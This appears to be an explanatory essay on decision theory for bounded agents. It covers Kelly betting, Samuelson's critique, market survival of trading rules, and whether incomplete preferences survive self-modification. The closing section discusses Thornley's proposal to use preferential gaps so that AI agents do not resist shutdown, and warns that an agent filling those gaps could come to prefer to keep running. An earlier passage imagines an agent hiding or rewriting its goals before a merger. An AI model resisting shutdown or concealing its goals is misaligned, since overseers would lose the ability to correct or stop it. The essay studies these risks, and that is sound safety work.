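If the subagent sees its results, it can do some of the checking itself. The designer could tell it to take twenty bets and continue only if it wins at least seven. A sound calculation passes this test 94% of the time and a faulty one 9% of the time, so a very long series is then worth about +0.16 a bet to the designer. This doesn't help if the results come only at the end, or if the first few losses would be ruinous.

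### When the stakes compound

So far each bet has had a fixed size. An investor usually bets part of what they have, so each result multiplies their wealth and changes how much they can bet next time.

Suppose a subagent can bet any fraction *f* of its wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning. Each round multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* or 1 − *f*, and the average multiplier is 1 + 0.2*f*. This is highest at *f* = 1, so a subagent that maximises expected money bets everything every time. After 100 rounds, its expected wealth is 83 million times its starting wealth. But it has any money left only if it wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of about 6 in 10²³.

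John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the long-run rate of growth instead. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, he did so because maximising expected wealth means risking total ruin. The growth rate depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier,

0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest at *f* = 0.2. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses the same bet as an example. It compares Kelly's rule with one that divides average growth by its variability, under which the gambler should not bet at all.

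The table shows the results of betting a fixed fraction for 100 rounds, as multiples of the starting wealth *w*. The gambler is as likely to finish above the median as below it.

| Fraction bet | Average | Median | Chance of ending with less than at the start | Best for a designer with utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6% | −1/*w* |
| 20% (Kelly) | 50 | 7.5 | 18% | log *w* |
| 38% | about 1,650 | 1.1 | 46% | √*w* |
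| 100% | 83 million | 0 | almost 100% | *w* |

A designer would install the last rule only if extra money were worth as much to her when she was enormously rich as when she was poor. That might be true over a few rounds with small sums, but hardly over 100 rounds. If she cares most about the median result, Kelly's rule is close to the best. Staking more than 20% lowers the median and raises the risk, and at 40% the median gambler loses money despite the favourable odds.

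The risk-weighted designer would refuse a single bet of this kind at any size, because she values it at −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28 per unit staked. Yet if she must choose one fraction to stake in all 100 rounds, she does best with about 35%, well above Kelly's 20%, because a few lucky runs bring so much wealth that they outweigh her caution. As the number of rounds grows, her choice approaches the 38% that maximizes expected √*w*. Armstrong's argument does not apply here, because the results multiply instead of adding up, and the spread grows faster than the average.

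People may also bet differently depending on how the results of their bets combine. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects acted roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when bets multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when bets added to it. In each case, acting on that utility function makes wealth grow fastest over time.

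A bounded designer has a further reason to bet less than Kelly's rule recommends, which is that she may overestimate her chance of winning. If she thinks the chance is 60% and it is really 55%, betting 20% gives a median gambler no growth. If she bets 10% and the chance really is 60%, she still gets three quarters of the maximum growth rate. Overestimating the odds therefore reduces growth more than excessive caution does. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes an investor who bet 10% of his wealth when his own estimates gave a Kelly bet of 97.5%. Ziemba thinks a much smaller bet than Kelly's was right, partly because the investor might have miscalculated the probabilities.

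Shrinking the gains that the subagent sees is a less reliable remedy. In *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, Whitmeyer (2026) considers a Kelly investor with a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky asset that returns ½ or 4 with equal chance. The investor puts 5/6 of its wealth into the risky asset. Replacing every return with its square root shrinks the large gain from 4 to 2, but it also shrinks the loss, and the investor now puts everything into the risky asset. Replacing each return r with r/(1 + r) would always leave the investor at least as cautious as before.

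### Samuelson against Kelly

Samuelson also criticised Kelly's rule for many years. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, he accepted that someone who maximises average log wealth will end up richer than anyone who bets differently, "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows. He denied that this was a reason to follow the rule.

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson argued that Kelly's rule is not the best for other utility functions, however long the series. For utility proportional to a power of wealth, he showed that it does not become a good approximation either. For the designer with utility −1/*w*, the best rule is to bet about 10%, which over 100 rounds is worth as much to her as multiplying her wealth by 2.8 for certain. Kelly's rule is worth exactly as much to her as not betting,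 because the average of 1/*w* stays at 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1 in every round. The gap between the two rules grows with the number of rounds.

His lunch-bet paper had already argued against choosing whatever will more probably leave one better off. Under that rule, a person should accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also lead to choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

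Ziemba, who defends Kelly's rule, considers Samuelson's points theoretically correct. He illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 favourable bets, repeated 1,000 times. The bets had different odds, but each returned $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Starting with $1,000, the median final wealth under Kelly's rule was $17,269. It exceeded $100,000 in 166 of the runs, but was only $18 in the worst one. Betting half as much produced a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that Kelly's rule can take a very long time to win when the investments are risky.

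Defenders of Kelly's rule often answer by assuming the investor has a different goal. According to Ziemba, Harry Markowitz held that the rule is best in the limit for an investor who values the growth rate they achieve rather than their final wealth. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* argues instead that Samuelson's counterexamples depend on events whose probability shrinks towards zero over time. An investor who follows another rule will almost certainly end up with less utility by their own standard.

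That reply is persuasive against the designer with utility √*w*, who gives up a good median result for a tiny chance of immense wealth. It is much weaker against the designer with utility −1/*w*, because she bets less than Kelly out of concern for rare disasters, and people often have good reason for that concern.

*The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) gives a more practical defence of Kelly's rule. Different methods of measuring someone's utility function give different answers, and the best investments often depend on a planning horizon that the investor must choose somewhat arbitrarily. A designer who does not know her own utility function might therefore reasonably default to Kelly's rule. If she does know it, Samuelson seems right that she should use it, whatever will probably happen in the long run.

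### Which rules end up with the wealth?

Subagents that trade with one another take wealth from one another, and some rules may come to dominate. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study which traders survive in a market over the long run. Their main result is that in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, survival depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patient the trader is. Attitude to risk does not matter.

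Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) gives a formula for the case where the same random event repeats independently. Each trader has a survival index,

log β − I,

where β is the trader's discount factor and I measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. I is the average, under the true probabilities, of log(true probability / believed probability). Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

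For example, suppose the event is a toss of a fair coin. One trader knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is log 0.95 = −0.0513. Another believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 but has a discount factor of 0.97. His error lowers his index by 0.0204, from log 0.97 = −0.0305 to −0.0509, which is still slightly higher than hers. He saves enough to make up for his bad bets, and in the long run he drives her out of the market. If there is no risk to the economy as a whole, the price of a bet on heads then settles at 0.6.

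If all traders are equally patient, the one with the most accurate beliefs ends up with most of the wealth. Traders with logarithmic utility bet on each event in proportion to the probability they give it, which is Kelly's rule. Blume and Easley show that these traders' shares of wealth then change exactly as the probabilities of rival hypotheses do under Bayes' rule. For example, if two traders start with equal wealth and give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the price of a bet on heads is 0.6. After one head, their shares are 0.5 × 0.5/0.6 = 42% and 0.5 × 0.7/0.6 = 58%.

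Attitude to risk does not matter here, even though Kelly's rule makes wealth grow quickly, because the traders in the model also choose how much to save, prices respond to what they do, and the economy's total resources have an upper limit. Every trader also has a utility function that makes near-starvation extremely bad, which excludes anyone who bets everything. In incomplete markets, where some events have no bet available, Blume and Easley find that attitudes to risk can affect survival and that accurate traders may not win. All their traders maximise expected utility, so the results don't show whether a risk-weighted or maxmin trader would survive.

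A market that selects rules in this way keeps whichever ones made money, for whatever reason. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A designer instead chooses a rule beforehand, by her own beliefs and utility, and she may not care who ends up richest. For example, the impatient trader with correct beliefs consumes early, as she wanted to, even if others become richer.

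Selection can also favour different rules at different times. Suppose a million subagents bet everything on the 60% gamble and another million follow Kelly's rule. After 20 rounds, about 37 of the first group still have money, each with more than a million times its original wealth, while no Kelly bettor can have more than about 38 times. A designer who copied the richest subagents at that point would install the rule that bets everything. After another 20 rounds, almost certainly none of the first group would have any money left.

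## Do incomplete preferences survive self-modification?

The agents discussed so far can all compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good. A bounded agent may be unable to, perhaps because it has not had time to work out how to weigh its goals against one another. Its preferences then violate completeness, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so it does not maximise expected utility. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent would make its preferences complete if it could rewrite itself.

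### Gaps that a dollar does not close

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes preferential gaps from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have a preferential gap, meaning that they prefer neither, even if a dollar comes with the egg. Call the egg A, the egg with the dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to represent each lack of preference as equal utility. A and A+ would then both have the same utility as B, and the agent could not prefer A+ to A.

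Suppose the agent has A+ and somebody offers it B in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade B for A for the same reason, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar. If it decides on each offer by tossing a coin, it makes both trades one time in four. A series of trades like this is a money pump.

Cyclic preferences are more dangerous than incomplete ones. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who prefers a job as a full professor at $5,000 to one as an associate professor at $5,500, the associate job to one as an assistant professor at $6,000, and the assistant job to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic is a full professor again and has lost $60.

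An academic who foresaw all the offers would stop partway, but Gustafsson has another version in which foresight does not help. The dean first offers to confirm the full professorship for $20. If the academic declines, the dean offers the associate post, and after a second refusal, the assistant post. Anyone who declines all three keeps the full professorship for nothing. But the academic would accept the last offer, and so would accept the second to avoid it. The academic therefore pays the $20, because the first choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post.

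At every step, the academic strictly prefers the choice that leads to the loss. The agent with the egg never has to make either swap, so Thornley calls its money pump "non-forcing".

### A committee with vetoes

An agent can avoid the loss by keeping what it has unless it is offered something strictly better. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) shows that such an agent behaves like a committee of utility maximisers who can each veto any change. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

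If the number of options is finite and the preferences contain no cycle, a committee can represent them. Its members must all agree, whereas the advisers of a BRIA bid for the right to decide alone. Two members are enough for the egg and the album. From best to worst, one ranks the options A+, A, B, and the other ranks them B, A+, A. Both want the dollar, but they disagree about whether B is better than A or A+.

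Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth among themselves, so what a market as a whole will accept depends on who became rich earlier, even if prices are the same. He also hypothesises that people resemble committees more than single maximisers. The model leaves out uncertainty.

### Giving up a veto in advance

Vetoes can also stop the committee from getting something both members want. If it has A and is offered B, which it could later exchange for A+, one member vetoes B and the committee never gets the extra dollar. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members would do better to give up some of their vetoes beforehand.

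In the example, John and David share a pizza and receive three random offers to exchange it for another. Both give sausage a utility of 4 and plain cheese 0. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1, while John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gave up his veto, they could sometimes end with pepperoni instead of mushroom, but David might be worse off if anchovy became much less likely. Each therefore gives up his veto with a certain probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that the overall chance of ending with anchovy stays the same.

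Wentworth and Lorell do not specify the probabilities. If John and David start with cheese pizza, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four other pizzas, John should give up his veto with probability 1 and David should give up his with probability ⅔. The table shows the probability of each final pizza, in 64ths, and the average utilities.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
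|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Only John gives his up | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both give theirs up | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John does, David with probability ⅔ | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

The randomised contract moves 3/64 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so it benefits both however much they value anchovy. The simpler contract, in which both give up their vetoes for certain, also benefits both here, but David would be worse off if he valued anchovy at 3.6 instead of 3.

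If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks all five pizzas. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and a utility function can treat them as tied. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if one option beats another and a third is comparable with neither. They argue that such preferences always allow a beneficial contract, because the chance of the third option rises continuously with one of the contract's probabilities and falls with the other, so some pair of probabilities keeps it constant. Since a utility function can represent any other preferences, they conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or rewrite themselves until they maximise utility.

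*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an informal argument and points out several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if a far-sighted designer is setting up a short-sighted subagent. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. In the paper's discussion, one participant points out that some swaps can never come up because they would reverse something irreversible, such as a member's death, so promising to accept them gains nothing. Another notes that contracts can be expensive to make.

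### Choosing between whole plans

Thornley replies that an agent can avoid these losses without completing its preferences. It only needs a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After exchanging A+ for B, it refuses A. This refusal violates none of its preferences, since it does not prefer A to B.

This policy is based on past choices, so it would not help an agent that ignores the later chance of A+ and therefore keeps A. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley therefore proposes a broader policy, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest. If it knows that B will lead to A+, it will never keep A.

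Sami Petersen formalized this approach in August 2023. According to Petersen, the results hold for decision trees of any size, and the agent could not have done better given its own knowledge and values, even if its model of the world is wrong.

Wentworth objects that an agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley answers that it can treat uncertain offers as lotteries. Suppose John and David have mushroom, somebody offers anchovy, and there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer afterwards. Accepting anchovy, and then pepperoni if it is offered, is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John on average. Keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so the rule excludes it. If the chance of a pepperoni offer were 40%, John's average would fall to 1.8, below the 2 he gets from mushroom, and the rule would permit either choice.

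### Is there still a motive to self-modify?

Whether incomplete preferences survive self-modification depends on when the agent applies the Caprice Rule. Suppose a fair coin decides whether John and David get a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy, or an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni, with no further offers. Before the toss, a plan to refuse either offer is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John. A plan to accept either is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, so the rule forbids the plan to refuse. But if they apply the rule afresh after the toss, it permits them to refuse in both cases, because they disagree about each swap taken alone. A committee that applies the rule afresh at every choice may therefore still gain by committing to a plan beforehand.

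A resolute committee, which chooses its plan before the toss and sticks to it, has no such motive to complete its preferences. Any plan it would follow with completed preferences was already available, and the rule excludes any plan that is worse than another.

A bounded agent may find the backward-looking policy hard to follow, because it has to remember what it has turned down. It can forget any option that is worse than another it has turned down, but it must remember all those that are incomparable with one another. It also needs foresight to avoid situations where every available choice breaks the policy. For example, it might exchange A+ for B and then unexpectedly have to give up B for either A or something worse than A. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance and can predict its own later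 choices.

The Caprice Rule requires an agent to compare whole plans, but there are usually too many to list, so a bounded agent could reject only plans that are worse than another plan it has examined. Thornley argues that overlooking an improvement gives an agent no reason to change its preferences, because it does not know what it missed. That seems right for the agent, but a designer with more computing power might see the loss and fix the agent's choices in advance.

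Even then, completing its preferences may not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must pick A or B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, picking B would later lead to A+. In the other, picking A would later lead to B+. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. Thornley adds that designers can also gain by binding short-sighted agents whose preferences are complete, so the benefit may have more to do with commitment than with gaps in preferences.

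### No reason to keep the gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason either to complete them or to keep them as they are. If it prefers X to Y, it will resist a rewrite that would make it choose Y. But if it has a preferential gap between X and Y, a new preference for X only makes it choose something it already found acceptable. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley calls this a serious limitation.

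A small saving in memory or computation could then be enough to lead a bounded agent to complete its preferences. If the agent is going to toss a coin between X and Y later, it can toss the coin now and give itself a permanent preference for the winner. For a single choice, its chances of getting X or Y stay the same, so any saving from the rewrite leaves it better off whichever way the coin lands. Such savings seem likely, because an agent with complete preferences needs to store only one number for each option and no list of options it has turned down.

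Another participant suggests that the Caprice Rule itself completes an agent's preferences over time, since every refusal restricts later choices. Thornley agrees that this can happen, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

A bounded agent also has a reason to wait before completing its preferences. A comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an essay on whether all minds come to maximise expected utility, gives the example of designing a vase. A designer who combines weight, strength and cost into a single score must guess how much each matters before seeing any results. By comparing several good vases, she may discover trade-offs she would not have guessed. An agent that completes its preferences early may likewise fix trade-offs it would have rejected after more thought.

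### The first deal a committee finds

Committees with limited time may also sign a contract before they have considered the alternatives. In the pizza example, if John gives up his veto for certain, both he and David gain as long as David gives up his with a probability above 5/12. John prefers a higher probability and David a lower one.

Suppose they first think of the contract in which both give up their vetoes for certain. It raises David's average utility by 0.02 and John's by 0.11, so both sign. If they later think of the contract with a probability of ⅔, which would give each of them a gain of 0.05, John will refuse to switch, so the order in which they consider the contracts determines how they share the benefit.

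A clause that lets them replace the contract whenever both prefer another would not change this, but it would let them make later improvements for both, which a permanent contract would rule out. Anyone else who can influence which contract the committee considers first can influence what the completed agent will prefer.

### Merging with other agents

Being able to merge easily with other agents may be another reason to complete one's preferences. Wei Dai has argued that expected utility maximisers can merge easily by building a joint successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If John and David merged with equal weights, sausage would score 8, pepperoni 5, anchovy 4, mushroom 3 and cheese 0, the same order as when both give up their vetoes. Dai cites Tim Freeman's proposal that both parties supervise the successor's construction, then hand it their resources and shut down.

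According to Dai, this ease of merging gives other agents, including people, an incentive to become expected utility maximisers, either to join a powerful coalition or to defend themselves against one. Dai thinks this would be bad, because they would probably do it before they understood what they valued.

Critics reply that a weighted sum can be a poor compromise. If two agents each want as much cake as possible, and each further cake is worth as much to them as the last, unequal weights give all the cake to one of them and equal weights leave the division arbitrary. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would want to back out. Defenders answer that a successor with equal weights could give each cake to whichever agent takes fewer resources to supply, which might leave both better off on average than if they had stayed separate.

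Another reply is that merging depends more on whether others can see what an agent wants than on whether it maximises expected utility. Companies that pursue only profit are relatively easy to merge. An agent whose goals are in a neural network that nobody can interpret could not prove what it wants, even if it maximised expected utility perfectly. It might also rewrite itself before the merger to want cake more intensely, in order to claim a larger share. Dai suggests that the parties could estimate each other's original goals from their histories. That would be difficult if the other party were equally clever and had tried to hide its goals.

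*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that an economy might be a lasting alternative to a single maximiser. An economy has no fixed utility function, because its members gain and lose influence, yet it can become steadily better at getting things done. The suggestion is tentative because the essay includes no theory of how an economy protects itself from invaders or thieves.

One commenter argues that agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about other things. The essay's author replies that such an agent might still build subagents with different goals. For example, an agent that only wanted to map one branch of mathematics might do better with researchers who enjoy all of mathematics, because they would need less supervision.

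### Gaps as a safeguard

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown. Designers would train an agent to have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. The agent would then sacrifice nothing to make people shut it down earlier or later. The gaps would have to survive any improvement to one of the two futures, however large, and any changes the agent makes to itself. An early version of the idea prompted Wentworth and Lorell's argument, which they regard as bad news for the idea.

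In 2025, Thornley answered that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. But his argument doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the gaps either. Even filling them by coin toss would be dangerous, because the resulting agent could prefer to keep running.

Thornley and colleagues have tested the training method on simple reinforcement learning agents. They gave the agents less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length and hid their earlier choices from them, so the best policy was to choose the length at random. Thornley counts random choice as a lack of preference and reports that the method worked well. The experiment tested whether training can create the gaps, an easier question than whether the gaps would last in an agent that can rewrite itself.
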